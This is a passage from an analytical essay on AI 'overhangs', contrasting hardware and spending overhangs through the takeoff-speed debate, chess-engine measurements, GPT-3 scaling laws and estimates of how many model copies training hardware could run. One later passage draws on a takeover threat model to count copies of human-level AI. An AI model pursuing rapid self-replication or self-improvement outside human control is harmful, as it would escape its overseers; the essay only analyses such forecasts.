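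Yudkowsky's other main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same biological equipment as humans but far less than a tenth of their impact, and this difference emerged quickly on an evolutionary timescale. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities could remain available for a long time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this an overhang and compares it to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so sales leap once it does. AI developers, by contrast, are looking for whatever makes their systems more useful, so they should find the easy gains early.

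I think this is a partial success for Christiano because it explains the human case without implying that AI must develop the same way. But it applies only to gains that developers can see, since they can't pursue an improvement nobody has thought of.

### The case of one late insight

Bostrom had a case of this kind in mind. If programmers fail for a long time to find one key insight, AI might leap from below human level to far above it when they do. The last version before the breakthrough is then nearly useless (q₀ is close to zero), so the answer from continuity fails. Extra hardware doesn't help until someone finds the insight, so researchers haven't been foolish to leave it unused. This is the only defense of the hardware overhang that meets all the objections so far, but it assumes a great deal about how AI gets invented.

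*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the assumption grossly implausible, since human intelligence is complex and AI had progressed slowly but steadily for 60 years. A commenter there disputed the history and thought progress had been quite jumpy at times. AI Impacts lists some reasons to take the idea more seriously, including that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly. This suggests that intelligence might be conceptually simple, and so might take only one or two discoveries. But people have invented plenty of simple things before, and large jumps are rare. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress, though its search was unfinished.

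Christiano thought the history of insights also suggested gradual progress. In a passage that another commenter quotes under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Christiano writes that people have nearly always found the key insight long before they needed it, or found a weak version first and improved it over many years. Christiano's best counterexample is nuclear weapons, which had special reasons to be abrupt. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a large minimum amount of material. Yudkowsky added two counterexamples, the first airplane that could fly and AlphaGo, which broke the earlier trend in computer Go with only a little new technology.

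These examples show that a late insight is possible, but not that it's likely for AI, and it's easy to pick examples for either side. A forecaster who gives the single-insight story a 10% probability should give roughly the same probability to a jump caused by a hardware overhang, and use the formula only to work out how large the jump would be.

### What a chess program can measure

Most of this argument is about software that didn't exist, but in chess we can take a later program and find out how much hardware it would have needed. The forum user hippke did this in *Measuring hardware overhang*, the August 2020 post with the 10,000 simulated matches.

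Hippke measured strength by Elo rating, a scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. Slower versions of Stockfish 8 played each other and older programs, which tied their ratings to known ones. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert the number of positions searched into MIPS, and converted MIPS into calendar years. At full speed, the program's rating was about 3,400. It fell to Kasparov's level of 2,850 at 68 MIPS, just within the 1994 desktop's limit of about 70.

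The gap between Stockfish and the programs of the day peaked at a little over ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power. This roughly matches the formula, which gives about 100 copies for a ten-year delay when hardware doubles every 18 months. The gap was smaller on the very slow computers of the 1980s, where no program can do much.

Hippke repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), measuring how many positions Stockfish could search per second instead of relying on MIPS. He now estimated that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 personal computer, three years later than in the first version. Ordinary chess programs reached that level on a personal computer in about 2006. This reduced the gap from about 15 years on the old chart to about ten.

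The dates are less certain than the size of the effect. Hippke warns that the search speeds matched to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. By the post's figures, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searches 6,200 positions a second. In the 22.5 seconds allowed per move in the reference games, it would search about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating above 2,950. So the original date of 1994 may not have been far off.

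The repeat also shows how much a larger search is worth:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost when the search is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 108 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 175 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 335 |

Doubling the computation makes a big difference on a slow machine and hardly any on a fast one, although the individual steps are uneven. In chess, at least, someone with a large surplus of hardware would do better to run more copies than to give one copy a longer search. This is evidence against treating intelligence as proportional to the hardware used by a single system, though gains on other tasks may not diminish in the same way.

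Progress in chess looks much more like Sandberg's hardware-limited case. Programmers worked through the overhang without any sudden change. The first program to beat the world champion was fairly simple and ran on a supercomputer, and champion-level play then took about nine years to reach ordinary personal computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes progress since 1951 as fairly regular. The Swedish rating list has one apparent jump around 2007, worth a bit over five years of progress, but hippke suspected that a jump there at about that time was an artifact, because similar lists don't have it.

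Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, and cleverness alone would not have produced it in 1994, because its developers needed the computers of 2016 to write it. They test changes by having the program play thousands of very fast games against itself, and a game that takes one minute on a modern machine would take 100 minutes on one a hundred times slower. Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) raised a related problem and offered prizes for a fuller experiment. Programmers may have made chess software better in general, or they may have adapted it to bigger computers. Hippke's first post only ran a new program on an old machine, which measures the general improvement. To measure the adaptation, somebody also has to run an old program on a new machine and see how much computing power it needs to catch up.

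Chess is also not a typical problem. One commenter on Christiano's question pointed out that choosing a task with a long, consistent record means choosing one without a great breakthrough, since a breakthrough would have ended the record. On some other problems, the commenter wrote, a single paper had cut the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude. The smooth history of chess is therefore poor evidence both that AI in general will develop smoothly and that future algorithms will get two to three orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware, as hippke guessed.

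Programs based on neural networks, which learn from examples or from playing themselves, did worse on old machines. Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 reached the same level with half the computing power. That factor of two is small compared with a gap of a hundred or more. A bigger problem is that a large network may not run on an old machine at all, because the machine lacks the memory or the kind of processor it needs. Hippke rightly concluded that if human-level AI needs specialized chips, most of the world's older computers don't count toward the overhang, which stays small until manufacturers have made enough of those chips.

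Another commenter on Christiano's question used Go to show the difference between running a network and training it. The Go program KataGo, using one processor core and barely any search, plays at a level that older programs can't reach even on large clusters. A trained network can therefore play well on modest hardware. The ordinary computers of twenty years earlier might have been fast enough to run KataGo's network, but they were far too slow for anyone to have realistically trained it.

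## How did GPT-3 turn attention from missing software to missing budgets?

By 2020 researchers at OpenAI were measuring how much language models improved with more training computation. Their results suggested that developers already had a method worth spending far more on.

### A method that improved with size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Most were Transformers, the type of neural network that GPT-3 also uses. Each run used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had shared. The researchers measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

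When they chose the best model size for each amount of computation, the loss followed

**L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.05**

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same proportion, here about 11%. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude. The researchers saw no sign of it ending, although they knew it had to end somewhere because nobody can predict text perfectly.

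The details of the design mattered surprisingly little. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network did matter, since LSTMs, an older type, predicted the first words of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones. But researchers already had the Transformer, and the scaling laws suggested that they could get steady gains from it without another discovery.

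Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a larger budget. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. That advice is now mainly of historical interest because Hoffmann and colleagues revised it in 2022.

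Nobody had a theory that explained the power laws, so anyone who used them to predict how a much larger model would perform was extrapolating from a trend. Kaplan and colleagues called the relationships with model size and compute "especially mysterious", and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear.

### GPT-3 extends the line

In May 2020 Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, using nearly the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before. The largest, GPT-3, took several thousand petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with tens for GPT-2. The loss kept falling as compute grew by two more orders of magnitude, with only a slight departure from the predicted line.

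If the price-performance of chips doubles every two years, it improves by a factor of about 1.4 in one year. Nearly all of the roughly hundredfold increase in compute between the two models must therefore have come from OpenAI using more chips for longer, which corresponds to a larger S in the formula for effective compute.

In LAMBADA, one of the tests, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage. Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers had noted that doubling a model's size improved its LAMBADA score by only 1.5%, and had concluded that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76% without any examples, eight points above the previous record, and 86% when its input included a few examples. This was good evidence against that conclusion. Some of the test passages had also appeared in GPT-3's training text, but Brown and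 colleagues judged that the overlap made little difference.

The overlap resulted from a bug in the software meant to filter out test material. Brown and colleagues found the bug but couldn't afford to train GPT-3 again, because even OpenAI's budget covered only one full training run.

The belief that developers had the method and lacked only the money went further than the GPT-3 paper, which didn't claim that size alone would be enough. GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks that involve comparing two sentences, and Brown and colleagues expected pure text prediction to reach its limits eventually. They suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and other kinds of data such as images.

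The writer Gwern came close to that belief in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which called GPT-3 cheap by commercial and government standards. Gwern had expected the gains to start shrinking by about 100 billion parameters, and was surprised when GPT-3 passed that size without trouble. The essay's claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss seems to mix two units. It gives GPT-2's loss as 3.3, in bits, and GPT-3's as 1.73, from a formula in natural units. In natural units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter, which is much nearer to what the scaling law predicts. Gwern was more impressed by what GPT-3 could do, such as learning a new task from a few examples, which neither the loss nor the standard tests had led people to expect.

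### Orthonormal's remark and Jones's reply

In July 2020 the LessWrong user orthonormal wrote in "Developmental Stages of GPTs" that progress of this kind at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang. This is reasonable in the older sense of the term. If a method improves with every increase in computing power, developers have a reason to use hardware as it becomes available, so less of it will be idle when powerful AI arrives.

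Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, replied the same month with another post, *Are we in an AI overhang?* Jones defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI "for quite some time" but haven't "because no-one's realised it's possible". When somebody does realise it, the AI is much more capable than everyone expected. Jones worried that this was already the situation, and thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". The technology news site Slashdot reposted the passage containing this forecast, so it reached people well outside LessWrong. Jones later called the post "shrill".

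Jones's definition requires only that someone with enough money realize what the existing method can do, whereas for Muehlhauser and Bostrom somebody still had to find the algorithms.

Orthonormal and Jones could therefore both be right. GPT-3 made it less likely that hardware would stand idle for decades while researchers looked for a program. It also suggested that companies could afford to use far more hardware for the program they already had.

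By Jones's definition, an overhang exists only if people can already build transformative AI. But Jones's figures concern only whether a company could pay for a model 100 or 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, not whether that model would be transformative. Jones recognized this, and wrote that if a model 1,000 times larger was still no match for people, progress would hopefully slow to the pace of the 2010s.

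### What a larger run would cost

Jones put the compute for GPT-3 at about $5 million and guessed that labor had cost $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, and another $20 billion on capital expenditure such as buildings and equipment. At the same price per operation, 100 times the compute would cost $500 million, or 2.5% of one company's annual research budget. Jones allowed for $1 billion or more, but $1 billion is still only about 5%. The self-driving car company Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time, and Jones thought its technology was much further from the market.

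These figures are strong evidence that the companies could afford a giant language model, but the money was already paying for other things. Like the hardware in AI Impacts' definition, it would have to be diverted, and a company would do that only if it expected more from the model than from whatever it gave up.

Jones then estimated how much computation the money would buy, at $25 to $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. The high figure is based on the V100, an Nvidia data-center chip that costs $10,000 and performs 30 trillion operations a second. One petaflop/s takes about 33 of these chips, which cost $333,000. If they last a year, that is about $910 a day, which Jones rounded up. The low figure is based on the RTX 2080 Ti, a $1,000 graphics card. Jones put its speed at 125 trillion operations a second by counting its tensor cores, circuits built for the kind of arithmetic neural networks use.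 Eight of these cards provide one petaflop/s and cost about $22 a day over a year.

Cheaper chips account for a factor of ten in the 40-fold difference between the two prices, and counting the tensor cores accounts for a factor of about four. The difference is a gain in price-performance (P), on top of any increase in spending (S). But at $25 per petaflop/s-day, GPT-3 would have cost only $91,000. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching that price, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. Both prices also leave out electricity, networking and the time chips spend waiting for data.

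Jones described a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 as one zettaflop/s-day, costing $1 billion. One zettaflop/s-day is a million petaflop/s-days, so the cost is correct at $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. But GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the run would be only about 275 times larger.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
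| 100 times GPT-3 | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| One zettaflop/s-day | 1 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.64 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

A run 1,000 times larger would therefore cost $3.6 billion at the higher price, or $5 billion if we multiply Jones's own estimate for GPT-3 by 1,000. The mistake does little to weaken the case for a run 100 times larger, which was the actual forecast. It matters more for a run 1,000 times larger, because $5 billion is a quarter of one company's research budget, and a chief executive would have to explain the expense to shareholders.

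Jones called the argument beyond that point "theorycrafting". If the model was clearly better than people at a wide range of work, its earnings would attract more investment. Another thousandfold increase would take spending to about $1 trillion, which Jones compared to the share of the economy the United States devoted to the Apollo program.

### What else could get in the way

Jones considered several constraints besides money. The scaling laws might break down. Jones doubted that data, competition or running costs would stop anyone. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, but Jones thought the world's 130 million books alone contained more words than that. Competitors could train similar models and drive profits towards zero, and a page of output would cost about $2, up from a fifth of a cent. Jones conceded that longer inputs, networking and chip production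 might each take more than a few months to sort out. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and with the standard design the computation required rises with the square of the input's length. Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500, and Nvidia might not be able to make enough of them.

Those concessions weaken a forecast measured in months, and chip supply weakens it most. By Jones's figures, the chips for GPT-3 were about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales. A run 100 times larger would take a whole quarter's worth, so several companies couldn't all start one within months, however much they were willing to pay. Google was better placed than most because it had its own chips, TPUs.

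Jones's estimate of $2 per page is probably too high. Jones multiplied the running cost by 1,000 along with the training compute. But a developer following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues would use 1,000 times the compute to train a model only about 155 times larger, and running cost depends mostly on model size. A page would then cost about 30 cents.

The possible breakdown of the scaling laws was a more serious problem. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that two of their results conflicted. To get the most out of a growing compute budget, a developer should increase the data very slowly, roughly with the fourth root of compute. But to keep a growing model from overfitting, or learning quirks of its training text that don't carry over to new text, the developer should increase the data roughly with the square root of compute. (Jones's 10 trillion tokens come from this second rule.) A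 developer who follows the first rule for long enough should, according to one scaling law, reach a lower loss than another scaling law allows for that amount of text. The two laws can't both hold past the point where they cross, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. Kaplan and colleagues thought this number could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and that Transformers might reach their best possible performance by that point.

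GPT-3 was within that range, and a run 100 times larger would be well beyond the top of it. One commenter on Jones's post argued that developers could certainly train a much larger model but would run out of data before they ran out of compute. Jones guessed that the limit came from training on short passages and that longer ones would push it back, but was uneasy that hardly anyone else had brought it up. Another commenter put the crossing anywhere between 10,000 and a million petaflop/s-days, a more generous range than the paper's, and pointed out that GPT-3 was still on the trend line. People who took the scaling laws as evidence for a spending overhang were relying on a paper that predicted the laws would fail before a run of the size Jones had in mind.

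### Why hadn't anyone spent the money?

The first commenter on Jones's post raised an obvious difficulty. Google had invented the Transformer and had competent researchers, so why hadn't it already trained something much larger, perhaps in secret?

Gwern's answer, in the comments and in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, was that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had the people, hardware and budgets but didn't believe that scaling would work. Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, was too practical and too focused on the short term to spend so much on a speculative idea. DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by reproducing the parts of the brain one at a time. Each part might need a lot of computing power, but somebody had to invent it first. OpenAI had far fewer people and less money, so it couldn't beat DeepMind at that approach and bet on making simple methods very large.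 According to Gwern, rivals could copy this fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

The essay compares GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, which used an estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. DeepMind had therefore used about half as much compute as GPT-3 on a board game three years earlier. It could evidently pay for large training runs when it believed in the project.

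Gwern also quotes OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, who thought the ideas behind the earlier success of neural networks had been there all along. In his view, researchers had needed data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. The essay also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who made a similar point about the atomic bomb. Wiener thought the one secret worth keeping was that the bomb could be built, because scientists who know a problem has an answer are already halfway to solving it.

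This account is plausible but hard to test. Gwern was judging from the outside, by what the companies published and what their researchers wrote on Twitter. If the main sign that a company lacks conviction is that it hasn't spent the money, lack of conviction explains little about why it hasn't. Two years later Gwern reported that Google Brain and DeepMind had moved strongly towards scaling. We would expect this if they had lacked only conviction, but also if they had reasonably waited for better evidence and then got it.

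The essay still calls the unused resource a "hardware overhang" and concludes from it that "the limiting factor here is less hardware than human". It traces the idea to Moravec's forecast that AI researchers would have to wait for cheap machines. Gwern saw confirmation in the success of AlexNet, which a graduate student trained on two graphics cards costing about $500 each. Unlike Moravec, who had considered the wait sensible, Gwern thought the companies were making a mistake.

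Gwern and Jones agreed about the cause but expected different results. Jones thought GPT-3 would supply the missing realization within months. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern considered it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. Another commenter compared these organizations to carmakers, who had been slow to switch to electric cars even though they could see for 15 years that electric cars were the future.

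If the missing piece is a realization, persuasive writing about the overhang might help supply it. One reader worried that Gwern's comment might do this, calling it in effect an argument for other groups to compete with OpenAI. Someone replied that technology executives would almost certainly wonder why a competitor had something they didn't. The LessWrong moderator who featured Jones's post had considered a similar risk, but decided that the idea was already common among machine learning researchers and that discussing it openly would help people coordinate. A writer in 2010 could describe a hardware overhang without this worry, because knowing that an algorithm is missing doesn't help anyone find it.

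### Would a larger model pay?

Other readers thought the companies might be right to hold back. One asked Jones to imagine applying enormous computing power to the AI methods of 1997. The results would have been better, but perhaps still not good enough to sell. Large language models might be in the same position for another five years. A company that paid $20 billion to train a self-driving system also might not recover the money before its rivals caught up. The commenter asked whether there was more than a 30% chance that Google was right.

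The reply granted at least 30%, but argued that it would then be crazy not to bet $1 billion on the other 70% when the prize was a trillion-dollar technology. If the prize is that large and the winner keeps most of it, the bet is worth making even at a 1% chance of success, since 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. But Jones had already mentioned that competitors could train similar models and compete the profits away. Then the technology could be worth a trillion dollars to its users but rather little to the company that paid for the first model. The reply didn't address the question of who would collect the profits, which was the doubters' best argument.

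Another commenter couldn't see what Google would do with GPT-3. It would probably cost far more to run than the system that suggested phrases in Gmail, without being much better at suggesting them, and somebody at Google with the authority to spend $15 million would have to believe in the market. This commenter thought it was too early to enlarge existing designs and that Google was probably looking for better ones. Someone suggested using GPT-3 to summarize web pages and advertisements for Google's search engine, where even a small improvement could be worth billions. But the search engine already used a smaller language model, BERT, so only the improvement over BERT would count.

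A third commenter thought that returns on AI investment fell off beyond a certain point because progress still depended on particular breakthroughs, and concluded that "we don't scale because we can't currently scale". This is close to the view behind the older hardware overhang, in which money can't replace a missing idea. GPT-3 was evidence against this view up to its own size, and the disagreement was about larger models. Another reader asked for concrete examples of what a larger model would do better, so that people could check when one arrived. The scaling laws couldn't provide these examples because they predict only the loss, and Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss would lead to better results on useful tasks.

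Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised similar doubts outside the forum. In remarks that Mind Matters (2020) reprinted from the news site VentureBeat, he compared building large language models to an oil-rich country building a very tall skyscraper. He said the skyscraper takes a lot of money and engineering, but "there is no scientific advancement per se", and nobody worries about falling behind in tall buildings. He agreed with Jones that money had made the difference and that anyone willing to spend more could have a bigger model, but they disagreed about whether a bigger model would matter.

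### Whose budget?

In a later comment, written after former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic with $124 million, Gwern said that GPT-3 had used up the "small-scale industrial CS R&D budget hardware overhang". The phrase combines the two senses of "overhang". The unused resource is still hardware, as it was for Shulman and Sandberg, but it is unused because a company's computer science researchers can't get the money to use it.

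Gwern's comment seems to contradict Jones because they had different budgets in mind. Jones thought that GPT-3 had revealed an overhang, whereas Gwern thought it had used one up. Gwern meant what a research group could spend without asking for an unusual amount. Going much further would take a budget that was enormous for computer science but ordinary elsewhere, such as a tenth of what a drug company loses on one failed drug. Gwern kept this overhang separate from others that were still growing, including those from the falling price of computation and the low cost of running a trained model.

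The size of a spending overhang therefore depends on whose budget we count. A research group that can spend $5 million has no overhang, because training GPT-3 would use its whole budget. A company that committed a whole year's research budget of $20 billion could pay for a training run 4,000 times larger at the same prices, if it could get enough chips.

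## What changed between the two meanings, and what stayed the same?

Hardware overhangs and spending overhangs both involve a resource that goes unused because something else is missing, but they differ in almost every other way.

| | Hardware overhang | Spending overhang |
|---|---|---|
| What is idle? | Computers that already exist | Money, and the chips it could buy |
| What is missing? | The software for powerful AI | A decision to spend far more on a known method |
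| Who can supply it? | Anyone who finds the algorithm | A few organizations with very large budgets |
| Can outsiders see it coming? | They can see the computers but not the discovery | They can see much of the build-up but not the decision |
| What jumps? | Mostly the number of copies of a finished system | Mostly the strength of one new system |

In the hardware version, AI developers only have to take over computers that are already being used for something else, while in the spending version, manufacturers may still have to make many of the chips. *Taboo “compute overhang”* argues in its comments that forecasters should ask how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use if it wanted, not how much exists in the world. How much a lab could use depends on both money and machines. If AI became the most profitable use of computing power, the owners of existing machines would have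 a reason to rent them to AI developers, whose computing power could then grow faster than chip production.

Computing power is plentiful in a hardware overhang, so the missing algorithm could come from almost anyone. One commenter on the same post contrasted a world where only the top 100 labs matter with one where "a couple hackers in a garage" can produce a breakthrough. A decision to spend $1 billion, however, can come only from someone who has that much money. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones thought technology executives just had to start seeing language models as a business, but wrote nine months later that convincing them was "apparently much harder than I thought".

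Outsiders would get little warning before a hardware overhang ended. They can count computers, but they can't inspect a program that nobody has written or know how much computing power it will need. A very large training run is harder to hide. AI Impacts notes that monitoring every run above 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier than monitoring every run above 10²⁰. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives outside estimates of five leading developers' computing power and covers its use for research, training and inference. But a company can train a model on chips it bought to serve customers, so outsiders may know about the capacity without knowing about the run.

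The two meanings differ mainly in whether the sudden increase is in inference or in training. Once someone finds the missing program in a hardware overhang, the spare computers can run many copies of it, perhaps a thousand, depending on how long the delay was. In a spending overhang, a company puts a hundred times more computation into training and gets one model that is much better than the last. The division isn't perfect, because Sandberg also allowed for a larger or faster system as well as more copies, and it is even less clear with neural networks.

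### Hardware that helps to make the software

The older meaning of "overhang" assumes that people write the software and computers run it. Buying more computers then does little to get the program written sooner, so hardware can pile up for decades while the programmers are stuck.

In deep learning, people write a training procedure, and computers use it to set the model's parameters. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are most of what an earlier writer would have called its software. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes how simple networks gain abilities when developers make them very large, although many researchers had expected those abilities to require "complicated architectures & fancy algorithms". The essay's main case is GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples, which OpenAI had not designed the model to do.

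A developer with spare hardware can therefore use it to get better software sooner. Suppose some ability needs 100 times the effective compute of today's best model. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and nothing else changes, the wait is 4.2 years. With ten times as much hardware, algorithms have to contribute only the remaining factor of ten, which takes 2.1 years, and with 100 times as much hardware there is no wait.

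In the older picture, the amount of hardware doesn't affect the length of the wait, so a long wait produces a large surplus. In the newer picture, the wait is shorter when the surplus is large, and developers who understand this won't let the surplus build up. A spending overhang is still possible because developers might not understand this or might lack the money.

A takeoff model published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, treats software and hardware as interchangeable in the same way. It also assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging current methods, without discovering a new kind of algorithm. That assumption is reasonable to explore, but it rules out a hardware overhang in the old sense, so the model can't be evidence against one.

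It is uncertain how far computation can replace better methods. AI Impacts asks, without answering, how much weaker than GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3, a model trained with as much computation in 2018 would have been. If it would have been almost as good, developers in 2018 mainly lacked money. If it would have been far worse, they also needed the ideas of the following years, and a bigger budget would have bought them much less. AI Impacts adds that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or worth using, only at a larger scale, which fits Moravec's view that learning programs suit big machines.

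Deep learning therefore weakened the older view without refuting it. Current methods might be unable to produce human-level AI at any affordable size, in which case an important insight could still be missing. When somebody found it, an enormous stock of chips would be available to run the resulting AI.

### Gwern's "neural net overhang"

In a 2020 comment on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Gwern called the gap between training and running costs the "neural net overhang". Gwern wrote that creating a powerful network costs millions of times more than running it, so its owners can run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

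By Jones's figures, GPT-3 cost $5 million to train and could write 500 pages for a dollar. Training it cost as much as writing 2.5 billion pages, or 25 million times as much as writing 100 pages. "Millions of times" is fair for a job of that size, but the ratio depends on how much the model writes, and it can keep running for as long as somebody pays. The number of copies the training hardware can run at once is a more useful measure.

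Training takes three times as much computation per token as generating text. If a developer trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, and each copy writes r tokens a second, the same hardware can run

**copies = 3D ÷ (T × r)**

The number of parameters cancels out, because making a model larger increases the compute needed to train on a token and to write one by the same factor. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. If training lasted 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, and each copy writes ten tokens a second, about three times as fast as people talk, the training hardware can run about 35,000 copies.

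Now suppose a company decides to spend 100 times as much and uses 100 times as many chips for the same 30 days.

| Training run | Parameters | Training tokens | Copies on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 35,000 |
| 100 times the compute, mostly for a larger model | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 120,000 |
| 100 times the compute, divided equally | 1.75 trillion | 3 trillion | 350,000 |

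The middle row follows the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, and the last row increases the model and its training data by the same factor. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, so the real numbers of copies would be lower. But in either case, the company gets a much stronger model than GPT-3, and it can run more copies of that model than GPT-3's hardware could run of GPT-3. The jump in spending produces the many copies that the hardware version predicted, although no surplus of computers had built up before the software existed.

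When developers increase model size and data together, training costs rise roughly as the square of running costs. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* concludes that the more expensive an AI is to train, the more copies its training budget can run. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation of GPT, from 3 million of GPT-5 to 30 million of GPT-6. The last row of the table shows the same increase, if each generation uses 100 times the compute of the one before.

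This weakens Shulman and Sandberg's case for expecting early AI to spread gradually. Even when hardware is the only thing that limits developers, running a trained neural network takes only a tiny part of the hardware used to train it, so early AI could arrive in large numbers too.

The spending meaning also partly answers AI Impacts' objection that copying can amplify a jump in capability but can't create one. Spending on a single training run can jump, and the resulting model may then be much better than the software it replaces. Copying spreads that improvement quickly. If spending grows smoothly, the objection still holds, because the overhang lets many copies of each slightly better model run but doesn't make the improvements any larger.

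### How many copies, and of what?

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* applies the same reasoning to human-level AI. It assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million copies for about a year each. These inputs come from a forecasting report with wide error bars. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, the same amount would run a tenth as many copies.

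In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), the forum user devrandom started from an existing model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta had trained on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. Each chip could generate about 2,000 tokens a second, so at 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives tens of thousands of chips for training and a few dozen for each running instance, which suggests only about a thousand instances. The models differ in size, but much of the gap probably comes from the definition of a copy. A model loaded onto a set of chips can work on many requests at once, and devrandom counts each stream of text as a separate copy.

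A million copies of one model have an advantage over a million people, because if the developer improves one copy with further training, all the others can have the same improvement almost at once. But the copies also share blind spots, as a commenter on devrandom's post objected. Another commenter doubted that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 working together would be as smart as a GPT-7, since combining many answers from one model had brought only modest gains. That criticism applies more to what the copies could discover than to how much routine work they could do.

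Another commenter on Jones's post found the high cost of training reassuring, because an AI couldn't quickly retrain itself into something much better. Gwern replied that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from examples without any retraining, and that developers could use a trained network to train smaller ones, sometimes a hundredth of the size. These are good reasons to expect a trained model to spread into new uses quickly, but they don't show that the model could soon produce a much stronger one, which would normally take another expensive training run.

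Running costs could also limit the number of copies. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* puts the cost of 750 words from GPT-3 at 6 cents. The same text from a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would then cost $60, about what a good human writer might charge. The 6 cents seems to be OpenAI's price to customers, and it is much higher than Jones's estimate of the running cost. Still, owners will run fewer copies if the hardware could earn more doing something else.

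A stronger reason for doubt came later, when developers found that a model can solve harder problems if it does much more computation on each one before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that if each copy uses 100 times as much computation, the training hardware can run only 1% as many copies. The 350,000 copies in the table would become 3,500. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers time to study them before they became common. This is close to Sandberg's gradual takeoff, except that the expense comes from long reasoning and not from a program that barely fits on the machine.

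More recent estimates are still large. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI will be able to run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He says this matches the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates about 7 million digital workers by comparing the tokens AI systems process each day with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes. But it counts only work on tasks that AI could already do, so a huge number of copies wouldn't necessarily be able to replace people at everything.

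### Did the meaning really shift?

Usage in 2020 and 2021 suggests that the meaning changed, since Jones and Gwern both wrote about overhangs in which the missing piece was no longer an algorithm. Other meanings appeared at about the same time. One reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?*, who admitted to "seeing overhangs everywhere", proposed an "architecture overhang" in chip designs that had lacked a good use and an "inference overhang" much like Gwern's.

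The idea behind the newer sense goes back at least to Moravec's budget argument of 1998. In 2018, under the heading "One algorithm", AI Impacts considered the possibility that deep learning was already the method for general intelligence and needed only more hardware and some adjustments. It noted that people traditionally expected gradual progress in that case, although some argued for a jump. But its definition of hardware overhang from the same year still required the software to be missing.

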